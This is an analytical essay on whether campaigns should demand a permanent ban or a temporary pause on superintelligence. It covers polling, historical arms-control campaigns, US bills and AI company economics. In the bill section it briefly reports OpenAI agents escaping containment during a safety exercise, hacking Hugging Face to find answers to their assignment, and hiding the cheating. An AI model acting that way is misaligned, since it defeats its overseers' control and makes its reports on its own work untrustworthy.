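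This is encouraging for advocates of a permanent ban, since people with little power imposed an absolute norm on powerful people. But the taboo covers only the first use of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most states never to acquire them, lets five states keep theirs pending disarmament. A ban on building superintelligence would resemble a ban on possessing nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers have never accepted.

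Ordinary Americans also seem less attached to the taboo than this history suggests. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) ran a survey experiment that varied how effectively nuclear and conventional weapons would destroy an important target. Respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when those were the more effective option. Those who opposed using them mostly feared setting a precedent for other states to use them against America or its allies, which is a calculation about consequences rather than a taboo.

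In later surveys by two of these researchers about a hypothetical war with Iran, a majority of Americans backed a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports substantial support for nuclear attacks on civilians to shorten such a war, even though participants knew the United States would win anyway. But the level of support is unstable. Scientific American reported that answers in a study by Slovic and Post changed a lot depending on how the researchers presented the options.

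In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) tested more options and found a stronger aversion to nuclear weapons. They showed 1,046 American adults ten pairs of hypothetical strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory, randomly varying the weapon, the expected deaths and the chance of success (95% or 65%). When the nuclear strike had a 95% chance of success and the non-nuclear strike had 65%, participants chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time. Expected deaths affected choices most, but the type of weapon mattered even when deaths and chance of success were the same.

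The two results are compatible. Allison and colleagues suggest that people tolerate nuclear weapons less when they can choose from a wide range of alternatives. Most people seem to have a strong aversion to nuclear weapons as a category, but they will override it if the alternative looks bad enough, so few of them would count as absolutists by the test used on the settlers and refugees.

The nuclear taboo has nonetheless survived, perhaps because it mainly has to restrain leaders, who would have to justify breaking it to allies, generals and the United Nations. A norm against superintelligence might similarly hold even if the public doesn't believe in it absolutely. But it would have to restrain companies as well as heads of government, and it would come under pressure whenever a rival seemed to be getting ahead. In *Atomic Aversion*, people were more willing to use the bomb when it offered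 a military advantage, and governments may expect superintelligence to offer one too.

Moral language may also be the wrong way to persuade people who are not yet committed. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, describes a 2025 study in which Sagan and Valentino tested arguments for and against nuclear use in direct competition. Counterarguments largely cancelled the effect of most messages. The warning about precedent remained effective, while legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects. If opinion on AI works the same way, "this will get us killed" should win over more undecided voters than "this is forbidden". That warning supports a conditional ban as well as a permanent one.

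### A ban on landmines and a freeze on the bomb

Two campaigns allow a rough comparison of absolute and limited demands. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 to abolish anti-personnel mines. The American nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, but its proposal would have left existing arsenals in place.

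The nuclear freeze campaign drew far larger crowds than the campaign to ban landmines. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for the freeze, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In June, nearly a million people rallied in New York, though other estimates put the crowd at 750,000. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* records that about 30% of American voters had a freeze referendum on their ballot that autumn, across ten states and 37 cities and counties. The landmine campaign had no comparable mass following and worked through more than 1,000 organisations and a group of sympathetic governments.

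So a limited demand can mobilise people very well. The freeze campaign probably benefited from people's existing horror of nuclear weapons, which supporters could express without demanding abolition. The moral weight of the issue seems to have mattered more to turnout than whether the demand was absolute.

Demanding an absolute prohibition made more difference in negotiations. In 1996 governments agreed to restrict landmines without banning them, and campaigners rejected the agreement as inadequate. Canada then invited willing states to sign a total ban by the end of 1997. At the final talks the United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a nine-year delay. The campaigners wanted no exceptions, the other governments refused both requests, and the United States stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, and the campaign shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize.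 More than 160 states eventually joined, but Russia, China and the United States never did, and several European members have since left.

The freeze campaign was much more exposed to bargaining. In 1982 the House of Representatives rejected an "immediate freeze" by two votes. In May 1983 it passed a weaker resolution that made the freeze depend on weapons reductions within a period negotiators would set, according to the news report *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) says that the Republican-controlled Senate blocked even that resolution and that the freeze never became national policy.

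President Reagan also competed for the freeze campaign's supporters. In March 1983 he announced a missile defence programme, which promised safety from nuclear attack without any agreement to stop building weapons. When he later took up disarmament himself, the movement lost momentum, according to a retrospective by the Foreign Policy Association, and people lost sight of the freeze. A president cannot easily draw supporters away from a campaign with an absolute demand in this way, because it is obvious whether he has met the demand.

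But the freeze campaign may have achieved more than a count of laws suggests. In December 1982 Congress held up money for the MX missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credited the movement with this defeat, and called it the first that any modern president had suffered over a major weapons programme. Common Dreams also credits the movement with helping bring Reagan to the negotiating table. The historian Lawrence Wittner judges that, with help from disarmament groups at home and abroad, the campaign had achieved its goals by the early 1990s. That is probably too generous, since the Soviet Union was collapsing for reasons of its own. Still, the arms cuts that followed affected the most dangerous weapons in the world, while the landmine ban left out the largest military powers.

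Two campaigns are too few to settle the question, and these two differed in more than their demands. Most of the states that signed the landmine treaty could manage without mines, whose victims were visible and sympathetic. Nuclear weapons were central to the security of both superpowers. Superintelligence is more like nuclear weapons in this respect, and it has no victims for a campaign to show. The landmine treaty still saved many people from being maimed without the great powers, but a superintelligence treaty that attracted 120 states and left out the United States and China, where the leading developers are, might not stop a single project.

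### Is superintelligence sacred to anyone yet?

Making a ban permanent would help mobilise people only if a fair number of them already saw the matter as sacred, or could come to see it that way. The best available figures are in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). This University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 included several questions about whether creating AI is morally wrong.

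| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create AI | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
| Creating AI is a matter of right and wrong | 24.2% | 36.8% | 39.0% |
| Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |

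The first statement is close to the test that identified absolutists among the settlers and refugees, because it rules out any trade for benefits. Just over a quarter of Americans agreed with it, but only 7.1% agreed strongly. Most respondents did not treat the creation of AI as a moral question.

In the same survey, a larger share of respondents, 59.4%, agreed that the use of AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should never be crossed". At least 32% of the sample must have agreed with this statement, which sounds like a taboo, without agreeing that creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits. These respondents seem uneasy about where AI is heading but still willing to hear how they would benefit.

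These figures probably understate moral opposition to superintelligence. Eom and colleagues asked about AI in general and gave examples such as self-driving cars and music recommendations, and few people have moral objections to music recommendations. On the other hand, Bryson Gillette did not ask the 30% who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI whether a large enough benefit would change their minds. A pollster could find out by offering some of them a yearly payment from AI profits and seeing whether their opposition softened or hardened. Until then, a reasonable guess is that between 5% and 25% of American adults are committed absolutists. Even 5% would be more than ten million people, which is plenty for a movement but far from a majority.

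Religion is one way the number could grow. In 1983 American Catholic bishops voted 238 to 9 for a pastoral letter calling for a halt to the nuclear arms race, although the Reagan administration had tried to get them to say "curb" instead. That gave the freeze the backing of an institution with a presence in every state. The Vatican's 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, warned that putting a human artefact in the place of God is idolatry, but it also treated technology as a fruit of human creativity that people can use well, and it did not call for abolition.

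Individual religious figures have gone further by signing the 2025 Statement. They include Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who was among Donald Trump's earliest supporters, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Their signatures commit nobody else in their churches. The text they signed is conditional, which would make it an odd choice for anyone who thought creating superintelligence was a sin in itself.

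The political range of the signatories is just as wide. The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. So did five Nobel laureates and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. But they signed in support of a conditional ban, and fewer of them would probably support a permanent one.

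### The price of refusing to bargain

An absolute prohibition loses the support of some people who agree with most of it. About a third of Americans would allow superhuman AI once it is safe. A campaign for a permanent ban has to tell them that safety is not enough, and some of them will then prefer regulation. The Sanders and Casar bill has already lost Marcus's support, partly because it is permanent.

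Outraged people can also turn on their allies. Tetlock and colleagues asked their students about a member of the student government who had not endorsed selling adoption rights but refused to oppose funding for a group that had invited a speaker in favour of it. Students who were more outraged by taboo trades were more inclined to condemn him, though the correlations were modest (about 0.3 to 0.4). A movement with many absolutists might similarly attack a senator who agreed to discuss what a safety test should contain, even if that senator was its best hope of passing anything.

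This makes polarisation more likely, and the movement would have much to lose from it. Concern about AI does not yet divide Americans by party. In the Wisconsin survey, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans placed AI in the top two categories of risk to society. But Trump's White House was hostile to arguments about extinction when the Statement appeared. If supporting a ban came to signal opposition to the president, Republican signatories would find it harder to keep their support. Partisans could fight over a moderate demand too, but they would find it easier to agree on.

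Absolutists also find it hard to accept a partial victory. Freeze supporters could welcome cuts in nuclear weapons as progress, even though nobody had agreed to the freeze. Someone who believes superintelligence must never exist may see a ten-year pause as permission to build it in the eleventh year. Campaign leaders could privately think the pause worth having but be unable to recommend it to their members.

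The study of settlers and refugees suggests that companies seeking a compromise with absolutists might get further with a symbolic concession than with money. They could, for example, publicly renounce superintelligence as a goal and apologise for having raced towards it. But in the concessions that worked in the experiment, the other side gave up a claim that it also held sacred. A company that apologised but kept its chips, staff and research plans would be giving up much less, and absolutists would probably notice.

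## Which of the two have legislators been willing to back?

Very few legislators have backed either. The leading proposal in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI, so a member who signs it endorses both. Its lead sponsors are Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Some critics have objected specifically to the ban or to the pause, so the objections to the bill are more informative than its list of sponsors.

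### What the bill would ban and what it would pause

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026, after several AI companies lost control of their systems over the summer. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find the answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sanders' office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

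At that stage the sponsors had published only a summary. They released the full text on 23 September, and the bill is now S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The definition of superintelligence seems to have changed between the two versions. The summary by Sanders and Casar covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That definition would have permanently banned human-level AI. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and Axios reported that the company's president thought it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. The permanent ban could therefore have applied to a product already released.

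The introduced text is narrower, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, because one part of its definition now covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. In Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the Associated Press also described the threshold as exceeding human ability, so the sponsors appear to have dropped human-level AI from this part. The other part covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however limited it is otherwise.

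A clause on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" may widen the ban again. These include the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill bans systems that display them, whereas Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the regulator. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating in July, so an outright ban on systems that can deceive people would cover existing models. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, worries particularly about the breadth of "self-improvement", since software that automatically tunes a model's settings is a weak form of it.

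The pause has a much lower threshold. It would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, about the scale of GPT-4 by Stop AI's estimate. It would start immediately and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release.

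This end condition only requires the government to finish setting up a regulator. Unlike the one in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement, it doesn't require anyone to agree that AI is safe. Setting up the regulator might take a year under a president who wanted development to resume and far longer under one who didn't.

Both halves of the bill carry the same penalties. A court could dissolve a company that broke the law, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare these penalties to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, with export controls as a further tool, but the domestic pause would take effect even without an agreement.

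While the pause lasted, nobody could legally train a system above the threshold, so the ban on superintelligence would add little until the new department let development resume. A company that opposed the bill because it would lose money this year would be objecting to the pause. The ban would matter more to people who care about where AI is ultimately heading.

### Who objected to which half

The few recorded objections fit this pattern. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, had pushed back on a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. That argument should apply with more force to a permanent ban, yet the critics Casar described aimed it at the pause, presumably because the pause would affect them first. (Casar is hardly a neutral witness to his opponents' views, and he may have chosen the objection he found easiest to answer.)

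Marcus, who isn't training a model, objected to the ban rather than the pause. He is the clearest example of a potential ally the bill lost at least partly because the ban would be permanent.

Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. Roll Call quotes no further explanation, so his objection could be to the permanence, the immediate pause, the prison terms or the new department. Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between President Trump and President Xi of China, so he may have disliked America stopping alone. If so, a purely temporary bill would have had the same problem.

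Some AI company employees did endorse the bill, even though it could put colleagues in prison. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". The bill's ban is permanent, but Scholz could believe this and still want Congress to lift it in 2050. Other supporters of the bill may also care little about whether the ban is permanent.

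Leading Democrats have so far backed milder measures than a ban. According to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026), progressives in Congress want the ban to be a priority for the party's presidential candidates, and Sanders said that candidates have to start talking about it now. Two possible 2028 candidates announced AI policies that month. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland published a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll also chose regulation.

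Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, responded to the same week's talks between Trump and Xi by asking for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", while Sanders urged Trump to seek a ban on superintelligence.

### A moratorium without a date

Sanders had already proposed a halt without a permanent ban. In March 2026 he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors said this would give time to create strong federal guardrails.

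The bill is about superintelligence as well as electricity prices. According to *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, its findings open with warnings about where AI is heading from Elon Musk and from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. But a later law would have to deal with a long list of issues, including government review of AI products, job losses, household energy bills, environmental damage and union labour on construction sites.

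The moratorium could also outlast a law on all those subjects. The bill keeps it in force until Congress passes legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A majority would have to vote for a law that explicitly ends it, so companies could not argue that a weak law on AI had ended it by implication.

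Legally, the moratorium is very close to a permanent ban, since Congress can repeal any statute and either one would last until a later law ended it. The main difference is that the moratorium's sponsors have said publicly what would satisfy them. This gives companies and undecided legislators something to negotiate over, and it lets a cautious legislator support an indefinite halt while describing it as temporary.

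The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, opposed the moratorium, predicting lost jobs and tax revenue, higher costs for families, less internet capacity and damage to American competitiveness. None of these complaints depends on the moratorium's lack of an end date, and a moratorium of two or three years would have drawn most of them too.

Press coverage also described both bills as markers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) described the moratorium as "laying down a marker on the populist left", and Forkast called the superintelligence bill a "legislative marker" in September. Republicans controlled Congress, so neither bill had a realistic chance of passing, regardless of how long its restrictions would last.

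### Bills with sponsors from both parties

The bills that attracted both Democrats and Republicans would stop much less. On the same day that Sanders and Casar announced theirs, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish guidelines on deploying AI agents safely. Companies would be free to ignore the guidelines, as Common Dreams pointed out.

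The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act goes further. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in the Senate in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. According to LegisTrack, the programme would also help Congress consider stronger intervention if AI approached superintelligence. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would lapse after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

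Permanence does not seem to be the main obstacle in Congress. This bill has a time limit, sponsors from both parties and no ban, yet LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no progress since the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and lists only one of the committee's 28 members as a cosponsor.

Another bill, from July 2026, would let the government shut down or restrict individual models it considered dangerous, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. This is a sort of pause, but it would apply only to particular systems, so members can support it without deciding whether AI development as a whole should stop.

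| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (ban) | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Superintelligence | Repeal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (pause) | The same | Work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | A fully staffed department and clear rules |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders (independent), Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Building or upgrading AI data centres | A later law that expressly ends it |
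| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Nothing, if developers submit to testing | Seven years, unless Congress renews it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Nothing | No halt to end |

Congress has passed very little AI legislation. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, published the same month, the chance of passing any AI safety law before the November elections might be remote. Because nearly every AI bill fails, the failure of a permanent ban is only weak evidence that legislators object to its permanence.

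### States and other parliaments

New York offers a better example of a short halt. Its governor, Kathy Hochul, has backed a one-year ban on AI construction, according to a video that accompanies Baeza Garcia's report. A governor has more to lose from an unpopular halt than a senator whose bill cannot pass, so her choice of a single year is some evidence that a pause is easier to win. But voters in Monterey Park chose to ban data centres permanently. Both measures concern buildings, which developers can put in another state or city.

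The European Parliament has voted to ban particular uses of AI permanently. In March 2024 it approved the EU's AI Act by 523 votes to 46. The Act bans, with no expiry date, practices such as social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people's behaviour and treat them worse for it in unrelated settings. Breaking these bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. Ganglani contrasts these fines with the prison terms in the American bill. However, few companies had built their business on social scoring, whereas several of the richest in the world are trying to build superintelligence.

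British parliamentarians have mostly asked for regulation. By December 2025, more than 100 of them had supported ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI wants superintelligence prohibited, and it probably gained signatures by asking for less than that.

### What a count of sponsors can show

Reports of the September unveiling named no sponsors of the superintelligence bill besides Sanders and Casar. Forkast had earlier written that the bill had no cosponsors, but nobody could have formally joined it before it was introduced. In its 26 October petition, *No More Blank Checks for AI*, Resistbot was still asking members of both chambers to sign on before 3 January, when the current Congress ends and any bill that hasn't passed has to be introduced again.

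Casar can attract more support when he asks for less. In August he led dozens of lawmakers in demanding that OpenAI and Anthropic release information about their security lapses. Many of his colleagues probably worry about AI but would hesitate to sign a bill this drastic. This doesn't show which part of the bill would put them off.

Even a complete list of cosponsors would not show whether legislators favor the ban or the pause. Sanders and Casar's bill combines a ban on a remote target with a pause on an immediate one, and adds long prison sentences and a new federal department. A legislator might refuse to sign because of any of these, or might sign only to get the pause or to please progressive voters with a bill that has no chance of becoming law. Comparing the bill with its milder rivals doesn't help much, because they differ in far more than duration. Since Sanders is behind both the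 March moratorium and the September ban, those two bills cannot show whether different legislators prefer different durations.

An amendment making the ban temporary would provide much better evidence. Suppose a committee member moved to end the ban on superintelligence after ten years unless Congress renewed it, and left the rest of the bill alone. Anyone who opposed the original bill but supported the amended one would show that permanence was their objection, while anyone who supported only the original would show that they didn't think a temporary ban was worth the fight. The vote on the amendment itself would be less useful, because members who wanted no restrictions might support the ten-year limit and then vote against the bill.

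## Do companies and investors resist a ban more than a pause?

If a permanent ban and a short pause cover the same systems, companies are likely to resist the ban more, because they would lose all the profits from those systems rather than receive them later. But a pause on everything a company is building now can cost it more than a ban on something it hopes to build later. The leading AI companies have so far supported slowdowns milder than either.

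### What a delay costs

Investors value a profit next year at less than the same profit today, because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. Suppose they discount future profits at 10% a year, so that $110 in a year's time is worth $100 now. Delaying a whole stream of profits by T years divides its present value by 1.1^T, so the share of value lost is

1 − 1 / 1.1^T

A one-year delay therefore costs about 9%, a five-year delay about 38%, and a permanent ban 100%. Investors in risky young companies expect higher returns, so the table also shows the losses at a 25% discount rate.

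| Length of halt | Loss at 10% a year | Loss at 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5% | 11% |
| One year | 9% | 20% |
| Five years | 38% | 67% |
| 13 years (roughly until 2040) | 71% | 95% |
| 30 years | 94% | 99.9% |
| Permanent | 100% | 100% |

At a 10% discount rate, a permanent ban costs investors eleven times as much as a one-year pause, but barely more than a 30-year halt, which is Yudkowsky's guess at how long the safety problem could take to solve. The loss from a conditional ban depends on when investors expect it to end. If they think it is equally likely to end after five years or never, their expected loss is about 69% of the loss from a permanent ban. Adding a safety test to a ban will therefore do little to win over business unless companies expect to pass the test fairly soon.

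The formula assumes that a company resumes exactly where it stopped. The company would lose less if it could catch up afterwards, and more if a foreign rival took its customers while it waited.

### When a pause costs more than a ban

Suppose that 20% of a company's value comes from the hope of building superintelligence and 80% from less capable AI. A permanent ban on superintelligence alone would cost the company 20% of its value. A pause that delayed all its profits would cost more if it lasted longer than about two years and four months. If only 5% of the company's value depended on superintelligence, the pause would cost more than the ban after about six and a half months.

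A pause on training would delay only some of a company's profits, because the company could keep selling its existing models. If those models provided 30 of the first company's 80 percentage points, a pause would have to last about three and a half years to cost more than the ban.

Fixed costs make a pause more expensive. Anthropic's are unusually well documented because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and must pay for much of it even if it goes unused. Chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers. If a pause stopped all of that research,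 customer demand would have to grow roughly fivefold to keep the same capacity in use.

That is possible for a company whose revenue rose 1,300% in a year. But many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Any chips left idle would also lose value as faster ones came out, and a one-year pause would use up a fifth of the life of a chip that is useful for five years.

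Anthropic could survive a short pause because it had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market filing. A younger developer with debts falling due and nothing on sale might not. If its money ran out after 18 months, its shareholders would lose everything in a two-year pause but would do better under a permanent ban that let the company sell ordinary AI.

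A permanent ban also gives companies certainty, so they could move their staff and money to something else. During a pause of unknown length, they would have to pay to keep a team ready, though a company that found this too expensive could close the project, as a ban would have forced it to do anyway. Certainty therefore favours the ban only if a company can't easily get out of its commitments, or if its managers would spend too long hoping for the pause to end.

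All this depends on how much of a company's value comes from superintelligence. That share may be large for the leading developers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as putting recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to build better AI models) at the core of its business plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has promoted a potential market of $30 trillion, about the size of the US economy. The company probably could not capture much of that market without AI that does a large part of human work.

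The strongest resistance to a ban on superintelligence would probably come from the few companies with a serious chance of building it. A broad pause would immediately hurt more businesses, including the cloud providers that rent out the chips. Anthropic alone has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

### What the companies have supported

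In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People can support building those tools without agreeing that it is time to use them.

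Their employers have used similar language. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepted that the world would need to pace AI's progress "at some point in the future". In June, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). The company had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so its investors apparently did not see this position as much of a threat.

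OpenAI has also paused model training on its own initiative. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An accident can evidently persuade a company to halt without a new law, but a company that halts voluntarily also decides when to start again.

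On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan for the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Under the plan, AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the call.

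Amodei has changed his mind about the value of extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models available then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This partly answers the "Pause to do what?" objection that Sanders faced in September.

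Amodei, the industry's most prominent supporter of a slowdown, still rejects both a ban and a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

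The legislation he outlined would still restrict companies considerably. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators. The government could block a model's release, or its training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could extend that wait substantially.

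The waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement without stopping it, because a company could keep using its older models for research while it waited. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). By the arithmetic above, that delay would cost investors roughly 3% to 4%. It is also much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would be so valuable.

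Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the training delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up, delaying the automation of white-collar work by about four weeks.

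### How much will shareholders put up with?

Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced these measures, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). One morning's trading proves little, especially since the shares had dipped below their initial price the week before. Investors may also have expected the news, because Anthropic had disclosed a training delay of more than a month in October, before it sold any shares (Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026)). But shareholders showed no sign of the panic one might expect if they could not tolerate any slowdown.

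Public shareholders would have little power over Anthropic's position on a ban or a pause. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its shareholders' profits against the long-term benefit of humanity.

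Anthropic's computing bills may constrain it more than the votes do. It told investors that it must expand its revenue "rapidly" to pay for the computing it has ordered. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether anyone's authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, which nobody will know until the company misses one. Anthropic recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone but then chose 14 for itself, which suggests that it already feels this pressure.

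Dire warnings do not seem to deter investors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages described risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic warned that autonomous models might take harmful actions at scale, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Its stock market debut then broke records.

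Lawyers include such warnings partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show that Anthropic wants anyone to stop it. They may still help campaigners, because a company that has warned its shareholders of human extinction can't easily dismiss the risk when it talks to Congress.

### Why nobody wants to stop alone

The companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs each value their prospects at 50 if both race and at 55 if both slow down, because slowing down together would save money and reduce the risk of a disaster. If only one slows down, its prospects fall to 35 and its rival's rise to 65. Each lab then does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer slowing down together to both racing.

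Anthropic has taken some steps alone, but Mowshowitz reads its filing as making everything beyond the resident evaluators depend on the rest of the industry. Its rivals' behaviour helps explain why. The day before Amodei's November essay, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

AI companies cannot simply agree among themselves to hold back better products. American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and such a promise looks a lot like restricting supply. Good intentions are a poor defence against that charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, rejecting its argument that low bids endangered public safety.

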